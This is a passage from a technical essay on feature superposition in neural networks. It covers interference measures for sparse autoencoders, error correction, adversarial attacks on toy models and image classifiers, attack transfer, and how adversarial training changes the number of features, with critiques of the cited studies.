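|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | Never | – | 0 |
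| B | 0.05 | 20% of inputs | 4 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1% of inputs | 100 | 0.04 |

Pair A has the most overlap and pair B has negligible overlap, but A causes no interference on ordinary inputs. B and C have the same average interference, which is frequent and weak for B but rare and strong for C.

Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 dictionary entries and 40 active at a time. During training, the squared overlap across all pairs of feature directions rose, but squared effective interference fell from its peak. Someone who measured only overlap would have concluded that interference was getting worse. In their most constrained SAEs, the directions of features that were often active together became nearly perpendicular, while other directions could still overlap.

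SAEs with fewer constraints kept much more interference. The average squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of each feature's own contribution plus $2I_{ij}$ for every pair. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, which most SAEs have, the magnitudes of positive and negative interference added up to 40 to 50 per cent of this total. The net interference was positive, at roughly 15 to 25 per cent. With random directions, the positive and negative terms would nearly cancel, so the usual estimate, which assumes random directions, misses this systematic positive interference.

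These SAEs still avoided much of the interference when reading the features. When features were often active together, each one's encoder direction was nearly perpendicular to the others' decoder directions. A coarse rule built on the encoder's readings would therefore need a smaller correction than one built on projections of $h$ onto the decoder directions $v_j$, as in the readout equation.

The new measure describes a learned dictionary and may not describe the network's own features. Suppose an SAE represents one feature of strength 2 by two identical entries of strength 1. The squared length of 4 then consists of 1 from each entry and 2 from "interference" between them, although there is only one feature. Costa and Tolooshams stress that positive interference need not improve the reconstruction or help the model.

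Co-activation also depends on the inputs. Pair A scores zero because ordinary inputs never activate both features. If an unusual input activated both, their overlap of 0.5 would matter, so an analyst concerned with the worst case still needs the plain overlaps.

### Stable regions and error correction

A description could stay nearly closed despite interference and a remainder if later layers erased small errors. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, the KL divergence typically stayed low over what they call a plateau of small changes to an activation, then rose roughly in proportion to the change.

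A plateau alone is weak evidence of error correction, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change and its curve therefore starts flat in any smooth network. Comparing real activations with artificial ones avoids this problem. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features and matched some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. Only the real activations had characteristic plateaus around them. The network therefore seems to tolerate small errors near the states it produces, and a plausible collection of SAE features is not enough to reach such a state. Either the remainder helps to place an activation in a stable region, or the features have to occur in particular combinations.

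A network might compute with overlapping features because this lets it use more features than it has dimensions. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width $d$ can carry out logical computations on roughly $d^{1.5}$ such features through many layers, if some of the layers correct errors. For $d = 4{,}096$, this is about 260,000 features, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

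A simple correcting function for features that are either absent (0) or present (1) is

$$c(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1.5).$$

The correction turns every reading below 0.25 into 0 and every reading above 0.75 into 1. It shrinks errors between 0.25 and 0.5, and applying it again shrinks them further. Errors between 0.5 and 0.75 grow, and errors above 0.75 make an absent feature read as fully present.

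With such a step after each layer, small errors would not build up with depth. The function completely removes the typical interference of 0.11 from the earlier example with 50 active features. But it turns the worst-case interference of 0.78 into a reading of exactly 1, which would make this false feature indistinguishable from a real one in later layers. Error correction can therefore make a description in terms of features almost exactly closed on ordinary inputs, but closure still fails on a carefully chosen input.

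## Adversarial attacks that use overlapping features

Error correction can remove interference of ordinary size. Whether it still works under attack depends on how much interference an attacker can produce.

### Random and aligned changes

Suppose 10,000 features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Their overlaps with a target feature are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1/64. An attacker raises or lowers each feature's strength by a small amount $e$ but leaves the target's own strength alone. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the target's readout typically changes by

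$$\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000}}{64}\,e \approx 1.6\,e.$$

If each change has the same sign as the feature's overlap with the target, every contribution is positive. The average size of an overlap is about 0.8/64, so the readout rises by

$$10{,}000\times\frac{0.8}{64}\,e = 125\,e.$$

With $e = 0.01$, the random changes move the readout by about 0.016 and the aligned changes move it by 1.25. The aligned changes also disturb the other features' readouts, but typically by only 0.03. The correcting function described earlier would therefore remove these disturbances but leave the false target feature.

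The directions here are random, so the attacker doesn't need any pattern created by training. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) discusses small changes that flip the output of networks with random weights, and efficient ways to find them. Interference counts as noise only for a given distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs outside it. Testing the bounded-influence criterion with random changes would miss the problem for the same reason.

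Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the same argument about pixels. If a classifier takes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. Zero-mean random noise doesn't shift the total on average. In their experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of attacked images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, and error rates on attacked images were 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for two kinds of noise.

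### How much an attacker can control

The figure of $125e$ is for an attacker who can set 10,000 strengths independently. In practice, an attacker changes an input, and the network computes the strengths from it. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 3,072 numbers, so small changes to it cannot change 10,000 strengths independently. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that a single change usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once.

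Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that an attacker who can change a linear classifier's $d$ inputs only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are not too curved, and it gave accurate estimates for the deep image classifiers they tested.

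The table applies this rule to the 10,000 features. The total squared change stays the same, but the attacker may now change some features more than others. This raises the unrestricted maximum from $125e$ to $156e$.

| Independent combinations of features that the attacker controls | Change in the target's readout |
|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | about $1.6e$ |
| 100 | about $16e$ |
| 3,000 | about $86e$ |
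| All 10,000 | about $156e$ |

An attacker who loses 99 per cent of the control still has ten times the effect of a random change. The table assumes that the available combinations are random with respect to the target, but the way a trained network maps pixels to features could make a given target easier or harder to reach.

The calculation also assumes that effects add linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption in image classifiers and found more nonlinearity along an attack direction than along a random one. The sums therefore only roughly approximate the behavior of real networks.

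### Vulnerability in the first toy models

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition made their autoencoders more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They allowed changes to the input of up to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the most harmful change for each feature. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

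A short calculation shows why overlap between features might make a network easier to attack. Suppose $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all of them, including itself, add up to $n/d$. The largest squared change that an attacker of fixed strength can cause in a feature's readout is proportional to this sum. For three features in a plane, this change is 1.5 times as large as for a feature that overlaps with no others.

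Elhage and colleagues increased superposition by making features rarer, which also changes the data, so their experiment shows only a correlation. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found a similar rise in vulnerability with stronger attacks, apart from a dip when features formed opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains attacks on real networks, because there are good explanations that do not involve it.

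Another problem with measuring vulnerability this way is that an attacker can also raise a readout by adding the feature itself to the input. In the example with 10,000 features, putting the whole change into the target's own strength would raise its readout by $100e$, compared with $156e$ through interference. But a network that detects a feature after someone has added it is working correctly. Interference is harmful because it can change the readout without changing the feature, so a good test must separate the two cases.

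### A task in which the true answer is known

Stevinson and colleagues built such a test. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, divided into $k$ blocks, one for each class. Each number is evidence for its class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then computes a score for each class with a second matrix $W_d$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions must overlap. The trained networks were more than 95 per cent accurate.

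An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's prediction without changing which class has the most evidence. Suppose four classes share a plane, with class 3 opposite class 1 and class 4 opposite class 2. Class 1's score is then its evidence minus class 3's, and class 2's score is its evidence minus class 4's. The attacker changes the evidence for each class by 0.02.

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
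|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.35 | −0.39 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 2. Half of the change in the gap between their scores comes from classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the choice between the first two.

In this example, every successful attack also exposes a closure failure. A closure failure is an error in the analyst's description of the network, which is generally different from the network's own mistake about an input. The two coincide here because an analyst who dropped the interference would predict that the network picks the class with the most evidence, and a successful attack makes it pick another class.

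Proposition 1 of the paper gives the most effective change of a fixed length for moving the prediction from class $s$ to class $t$:

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

Here $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads the score of class $c$. Each piece of evidence changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the difference $w_t - w_s$. In the four-class example, all four overlaps have the same size, so the attacker changes the evidence for every class by 0.02.

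Whether superposition makes such an attack possible depends on how the overlapping directions are arranged. If the directions for three classes point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, the score of each class is 1.5 times its own evidence minus half the total evidence. The total is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score. No attack can therefore succeed under the strict definition, even though the directions overlap.

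### Testing the predicted attack

Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks found by optimisation with the change that Proposition 1 predicts. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of zero. Adding a ReLU to the class scores hardly changed the results for the two larger networks.

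This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In a linear network, the predicted change is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and the optimisation method follows a gradient, so the two would agree closely even if no features overlapped. Other search methods also tended towards the predicted direction, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network, but any efficient search for damage should favour the steepest direction, whether or not overlaps make it steep.

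The better evidence comes from networks with as many dimensions as classes. These networks learned perpendicular class directions, so each score depended only on its own class's evidence. Stevinson and colleagues made 1,000 attempts at each attack strength and found no change that altered the prediction without also altering the true class. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. The gradient exists in these networks too, so the difference must come from the overlaps.

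They also measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack.

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also narrows the gap between the two highest class scores, which could lower robust accuracy even without interference. But crowding seems to matter a great deal in this task, because robust accuracy is 11.1 per cent with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2 per cent with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, although the numbers of classes are similar.

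### Attacks on image classifiers

Nobody can recompute a photograph's true class by adding up evidence, so for image classifiers Stevinson and colleagues used the standard definition, in which an attack succeeds if a small change to the pixels alters the prediction. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and placed a layer of $m$ dimensions just before the class scores.

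If attacks use the overlaps between class directions, an attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car should also change the scores of unrelated classes in a predictable way. In one such attack, the score for "horse" fell and the score for "ship" rose. For each attack, the researchers correlated the estimated effect of the pixel change on the other classes' scores with the effect that the overlaps predict, $w_c\cdot(w_t - w_s)$, where $s$ is the source class, $t$ is the target class and $c$ is any other class. They left out the source and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation.

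The table shows these correlations for two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with 100. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without an attack. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Dimensions per class | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
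| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Some of the decline in the correlations would occur for any successful attack. In two dimensions, every movement that favours the target over the source lies within 90 degrees of the predicted direction. If all such movements were equally likely and the class directions were evenly spread, the correlation would average about 0.64. This baseline falls as dimensions are added. The CIFAR-100 result is more persuasive because the measured correlation is 0.61, while the baseline in 20 dimensions is only about 0.18.

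Superposition in the last layer can explain only part of the network's vulnerability, because giving each class its own dimension raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. At that width, attacks fooled about 85 per cent of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 80 per cent at the narrowest width. Stevinson and colleagues point out that narrowing the layer did reduce accuracy on blurred and noisy images, from 77.2 to 50.2 per cent. They take this contrast as evidence that attacks do not succeed merely because a narrow network has less capacity. But removing most of the overlap between classes also gave almost no protection against attacks.

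The researchers accept that attacks can succeed without superposition, since an attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change. A simpler classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues establishes this more firmly than the transformer experiment, where earlier layers may still hold features in superposition. The classifier distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s with one weight per pixel and a single output, so it has no layer where features could be in superposition. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range.

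A network can also crowd its classes together without an artificial narrow layer, because weight decay tends to confine activations to fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions on CIFAR-10 and counted how many principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance.

| Weight decay | Components for 95% of the variance | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
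|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 0.79 |

The largest jump occurs when the number of components falls from 10 to 9, just below the number of classes. Weight decay favoured interference that supports the signal in the word autoencoder, and here it makes an attack's effects follow the overlaps more closely. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that common training methods may accidentally create vulnerabilities. The correlations alone do not establish this, because they concern the form of the attacks rather than how easily the attacks succeed.

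These experiments concern only the class scores. In a preliminary test on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the researchers replaced activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, one layer at a time. At three of the four layers tested, the reconstructions kept accuracy on ordinary images at 99 per cent but raised accuracy on successfully attacked images only from 0 to 1 or 2 per cent. At the fourth layer, near the end of the model, accuracy rose to 11 per cent on attacked images but fell to 86 per cent on ordinary ones.

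Deleting what the dictionary could not explain left most attacks intact because they changed the strengths of features in the dictionary. A description that tracked those features could therefore reproduce the model's mistake. An analyst who looked only at the unexplained remainder would miss these attacks.

### Attacks that work on one network but not another

An attack that depends on a network's overlaps should work on a second network only if the second has similar overlaps. Rotating all the feature directions together does not change their overlaps, which depend only on the angles between the directions. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two networks related by such a rotation have the same most effective attacks.

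They returned to the evidence task and varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together. With uncorrelated evidence, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently. In the paired version, evidence for one class came with evidence for a partner class. In the global version, the classes formed a cycle, and evidence for neighbouring classes often occurred together. The table gives the average correlation between two networks' patterns of overlap.

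| Evidence in the training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

The 5 per cent figure is direct evidence that an attacker can exploit interference even when separately trained networks have mostly different interference patterns. The attacks closely fit the feature overlaps of the network they were built for.

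The image classifiers were closer to the correlated case. With ten classes, the patterns of overlap in separately trained transformers had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay closer together. The researchers attribute this to classes that are hard for a network to distinguish. When they started with a transformer already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs. A shared pattern of overlaps may therefore disappear as a classifier improves.

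*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an older explanation for transfer. The paper argues that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that small changes can reverse. It defines a feature as any function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst allowed change. People ignore the non-robust features, but ordinary training rewards a network for using anything predictive. Because these features are in the data, separately trained networks learn similar ones, so attacks transfer between them.

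To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a classifier misclassified it, then labelled the image with the wrong class. For example, an altered image of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If attacks consisted only of noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats.

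| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 per cent accuracy. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint robust features in the altered images could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88 per cent accuracy in the random version. The fixed version is harder to explain this way because the visible features of a dog always come with the label "cat", so learning from them would reduce accuracy on ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns count as useful features.

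These results do not rule out superposition as a cause. In the four-class example, the attack lowers the evidence for class 1, raises the evidence for class 2, and also uses classes 3 and 4. A new network trained on many such inputs relabelled as class 2 could learn from the small amount of genuine evidence for class 2. The relabelling experiment detects predictive patterns in an attack, but interference could still cause much of the attack's effect.

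The two accounts are easier to tell apart when attacks fail to transfer. In the uncorrelated evidence task, the networks learn from the same kind of evidence, and the attacks leave the true class unchanged. If shared patterns in the data explained the attacks, far more than the observed 5 per cent should transfer. Both accounts predict transfer with correlated data, so the 98 per cent transfer rate there does not help to choose between them.

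Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found non-transferring attacks on image classifiers. He searched for changes that fooled one classifier but not ten others. These attacks succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time but transferred to a newly trained network 0.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary attacks had a similar success rate but transferred 52.1 per cent of the time. When he repeated the fixed-label experiment with his attacks, accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for ordinary attacks.

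His search had to avoid transfer deliberately, so such attacks exist, but a standard search does not usually find them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all attacks come from useful features. They also saw these attacks' failure to transfer as support for their explanation of why other attacks transfer. The evidence fits the view that attackers can use both patterns shared through the data and accidents of one network's weights.

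### The spin echo

The spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950, is a rare case in which physicists can prepare a microscopic arrangement that makes a coarse description fail. Many atomic nuclei behave like small magnets, called spins, whose direction rotates in a magnetic field. A radio pulse can set them rotating in step, which produces a measurable signal. Because the field is slightly uneven, some spins rotate faster than others, so they drift out of step and the signal fades.

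A natural coarse description would keep only the total magnetisation and predict that it stays near zero after it has decayed. But suppose a second pulse, at time $\tau$, turns each spin's lead over the average into an equal lag. A spin that gains on the average at a rate $\omega_i$ has a lead of $\omega_i\tau$ just before this pulse and $-\omega_i\tau$ just after it. At a later time $t$, its lead is

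$$-\omega_i\tau + \omega_i(t-\tau) = \omega_i(t-2\tau).$$

At $t = 2\tau$, this is zero for every spin, whatever its rate. The spins are back in step and the signal returns.

Immediately after the second pulse, the total magnetisation is near zero, as it is in a sample whose spins were never in step. Only the pulsed sample will later produce an echo, so total magnetisation alone is not closed, because its current value does not determine its later values. The arithmetic resembles that of the overlapping features. With 10,000 spins in random directions, the combined signal is typically about 1 per cent of its maximum, and it rises to close to 100 per cent when the spins line up.

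The experimenter can prepare this state without knowing the rate of any individual spin, because the same pulse acts on all of them and their own motion has already stored the necessary information. An attacker on a network has to find a different change for each of thousands of pixels, which requires the gradient or some estimate of it. But the attacker can choose which output to aim for, whereas the echo can only restore an earlier order. Random disturbances also weaken the echo as $\tau$ increases, while a deterministic network makes the same mistake every time it receives the same attacked input.

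The echo is also easier to predict from a coarse record than an adversarial attack is. An analyst who knew the earlier magnetisation and the timing of both pulses could include the returning signal in a memory term. An attacker prepares the input before it reaches the first layer, so the analyst has no earlier values of the resolved features from which to predict the attack. Any part of the attack that the analyst's variables omit enters through the noise term.

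## How adversarial training changes the interference

The attacks described so far target networks that have finished training. Training sets both a network's update rule and its feature directions, so what an analyst has learned about how the features interfere may no longer hold after retraining. A fluid's equation of motion, by contrast, never changes.

A network's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so its rule is then as fixed as a law of physics, and a closed description of it remains closed. But that description may not be closed for another network, such as a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), a version trained on a new task, or a network trained by a different method.

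Adversarial training is a useful test because it changes the training method while the architecture and the original data can stay the same. Researchers attack the network throughout training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training keeps interference small on average, while adversarial training keeps it small in the worst case. They offer this as an intuition and do not derive it.

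### Fewer features per dimension in toy models

Gorton and Lewis used autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Their first experiment, like that of Elhage and colleagues, changed the data along with the superposition. To avoid this, their second experiment compared ordinary autoencoders with new ones trained on equal parts clean and attacked inputs, keeping the features equally rare in both. The attacks changed each input by up to a tenth of its length.

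The adversarially trained models were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features, on average, as the robust one. Yet features were arranged in very similar ways in robust and ordinary models.

The measure of features per dimension is the sum of squared lengths, $\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$, divided by the number of dimensions. This works as a count if every represented feature has a length of about 1. But if every $w_i$ shrinks by 30 per cent, the measure falls by about half although no feature has disappeared. The products $w_i\cdot w_j$ also fall by about half, while the angles stay the same. The network then responds about half as strongly to any change in its input, so it also becomes less vulnerable. Shrinkage could therefore produce all of these results.

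An analyst could correct for shrinkage by multiplying the old rule by a constant, but losing features would change the list of variables.

The amount of superposition does not fully determine vulnerability either. Gorton and Lewis found that robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, and conjectured that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. An experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows directly that arrangement matters. It forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

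### Indirect evidence from an image classifier

Nobody has a list of the true features of an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a sign of superposition. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the four stages of ResNet18, using versions that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active SAE features, the more robust versions had lower reconstruction error. They say they have no hypothesis for what could lower it other than less superposition.

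One possibility is that fewer features are active on each image. An SAE leaves a remainder when more features are active than it can use, even if the features are all perpendicular, as in the earlier example with 11 features. Gorton and Lewis treat a larger number of active features as one way superposition raises SAE error, but that number can also change without superposition.

Another possible explanation is that activations vary in fewer dimensions after adversarial training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) cites work in which adversarial training made weight matrices sparser and lower in rank, but this may not carry over to activations. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) examined a ResNet-18 in which 12 principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance in the penultimate layer after ordinary training, compared with 143 after adversarial training. That paper gives the layer 512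 dimensions, while Gorton and Lewis give their last stage 2,048, the size in a larger ResNet. Either their description contains a mistake or they used a different network.

In the last stage, an attack that takes many small steps raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. If attacks work by activating many interfering features, the stronger attack should activate more of them. However, an SAE may also activate extra features simply because attacked images produce activations unlike those it learned to reconstruct.

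### Which features disappear

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training lowers the feature count because the network abandons non-robust features, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and so has fewer features to fit in. He used the same 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. This count is much less sensitive to shrinkage than the sum of squared lengths.

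In one experiment, all 100 features had the same distribution, and adversarially trained models dropped more of them than ordinary models did at all four levels of rarity. But Elimadi chose these levels because they lie in the range where this happens, so the result shows that the effect exists but not that it is general. When features were more common, both kinds of model dropped most of them, and when features were very rare, both kept them all.

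The main experiment had 30 features labelled robust, with their strengths multiplied by 6, and 70 labelled non-robust, with theirs multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every level of rarity. The ordinary model dropped none at the two rarest levels, so the training method mattered, not just the features' weakness.

The choice of amplitudes nearly guarantees this result. When each feature is active on a fifth of inputs, a typical input has a length of about 13, so the attack has a length of about 1.3. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack is about twice as long as all the active weak features in a typical input combined, and those features make up only about 0.25% of the squared signal.

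A network with a single feature and no interference would behave in the same way. Suppose the feature has strength $a$, the network reports a fraction $s$ of it, and an attacker can lower the input by $e$. Elimadi compares the output with the original input, so the error is

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,e.$$

The error is $a$ if the network drops the feature ($s=0$) and $e$ if it reports the feature fully ($s=1$), so dropping it is better whenever the attack is larger than the feature. With equal parts of clean and attacked training, the best choice is to drop the feature completely once $e$ is at least $2a$. An attack of 1.3 is well above this threshold for a feature of strength 0.2 and far below it for one of strength 5. The threshold is only a guide, because in the full model the attacker has to divide the change among many features.

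Elimadi proposes both this direct penalty and a second mechanism, in which non-robust features interfere more with the rest. The calculation shows that the second mechanism is not needed to explain the 70 dropped features, but it may matter more in the experiment with identical features, where the attack is only about 0.4 long and active features have strengths of at least 0.8.

His measurements of interference are inconclusive. The paper gives the interference matrix as $WW^\top$, which is 20 by 20 and compares dimensions. Comparing features requires $W^\top W$, which is 100 by 100. This may be only a misprint, since the results are given for individual features. A more serious problem is that he normalises $W$ first. If this scales every feature direction to length 1, it enlarges even those that training has shrunk almost to zero. The measured interference of a dropped feature then describes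 a direction that the network hardly uses.

Elimadi also found that each kept feature's overlaps with the others add up to nearly −1, and he reads this as a sign of opposite pairs. But three directions at 120 degrees to each other give the same total, since each has two overlaps of −1/2, and so do the five directions of a regular pentagon. The 30 kept features could fill the 20 dimensions exactly as ten triangles, each taking up two dimensions.

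A fairer test would give robust and non-robust features the same strength and let the attacker change only the non-robust ones. Elimadi acknowledges that his labels are approximate, because Ilyas and colleagues defined robustness for features that predict a class, and an autoencoder has no classes.

### More features after adversarial training

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether adversarial training always reduces superposition and found that it does not. They train an SAE on a layer and compute the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each SAE feature accounts for. The number of "effective features" is then

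$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, they count as 2.6. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. On toy models, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the known features.

They then trained image classifiers against attacks of increasing strength, varying the difficulty of the task and the size of the network.

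| Network or task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| Smallest one-layer networks | Fewer on every task |
| Largest one-layer networks | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one with too little capacity prunes existing ones. As this account predicts, the growth in the number of features in deep layers vanished when they narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width. With three classes, however, moderate attacks during training often raised the number of features and stronger ones lowered it, a result they cannot explain.

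Part of the growth in the feature count may come from the attacked images used to measure it. Bereska and colleagues estimated the trends by pooling measurements on clean and attacked images, and they used stronger attacks for networks trained against stronger attacks. Gorton and Lewis found that attacked images can activate many more SAE features. Bereska and colleagues report that the gap between clean and attacked counts was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial.

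### Whether the measures agree

Like Gorton and Lewis in their toy models, Elimadi measures superposition by the sum of squared lengths per dimension, but his explanation relies on a separate count of the directions longer than 0.01. Bereska and colleagues divide the number of effective features by the number of neurons. None of these quantities directly measures the interference between features. The table shows how four simple changes would affect each one, assuming the SAE recovers the true features.

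| Change in the network | Squared lengths (Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi) | Directions longer than 0.01 (Elimadi) | Effective features (Bereska and colleagues) | Products $w_i\cdot w_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction shrinks by 30% | Fall by half | Same | Same | Fall by half |
| Two perpendicular features turn until they are 60° apart | Same | Same | Same | Rise from 0 to 1/2 |
| Activity spreads more evenly over the features | Same | Same | Rise | Same |
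| A very rare feature vanishes | Fall slightly | Fall by one | Almost the same | Its products vanish |

In the second row, interference appears, but none of the three measures detects it. Bereska and colleagues' result therefore contradicts the claim that robustness always lowers the number of features in use, but it does not show whether interference rose or fell. Gorton and Lewis measured the products for one pair of toy models, though shrinkage could explain the difference they found.

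Their results for ResNet-18 can also both be right. Suppose an ordinary network uses 100 features equally often, with 20 active on each image, and a robust one uses 200, with 10 active on each image. The robust network has twice as many effective features. But if the active features are perpendicular and equally strong, an SAE limited to eight of them leaves 60 per cent of the activation's squared length unexplained in the ordinary network and only 20 per cent in the robust one, so Gorton and Lewis's method would measure less superposition in the robust network.

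Other measures also give conflicting results. In *Complexity Matters* (2024), one form of adversarial training lowered ResNet18's "effective dimensionality", a measure of model complexity, by 24 per cent, but in *The Easy Path to Robustness* the number of principal components rose about twelvefold. A claim that adversarial training simplifies a network means little unless the measure, the layer and the network's size are specified.

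### Fitted closures and learned regularities

Physicists also fit closures to data, so fitting alone does not distinguish networks from fluids. The turbulence modellers, for example, recompute the memory length for each flow. An analyst who had to adjust a few coefficients after each round of training would be doing something similar.

Every flow follows the same equation, so the modeller knows the form of the rule and needs only to find the numbers in it. But further training can change which features exist in a neural network and how they affect one another. In Elimadi's main experiment, 70 of the 100 variables in the ordinary network's description had no counterpart in the robust network's description.

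Training can also create regularity. Networks trained separately on correlated data can arrive at similar patterns of overlap, and adversarial training seems to encourage a related kind of agreement. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared pairs of networks that started from different random weights. After adversarial training, each layer of one network tended to ignore the same input changes as the matching layer of the other. This also held for networks trained on different datasets. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that networks trained by different methods had more similar layers after adversarial training. A closure for one robust network may therefore have a good chance of working for another, though carrying a closure from an ordinary network to a robust one is a separate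 problem.

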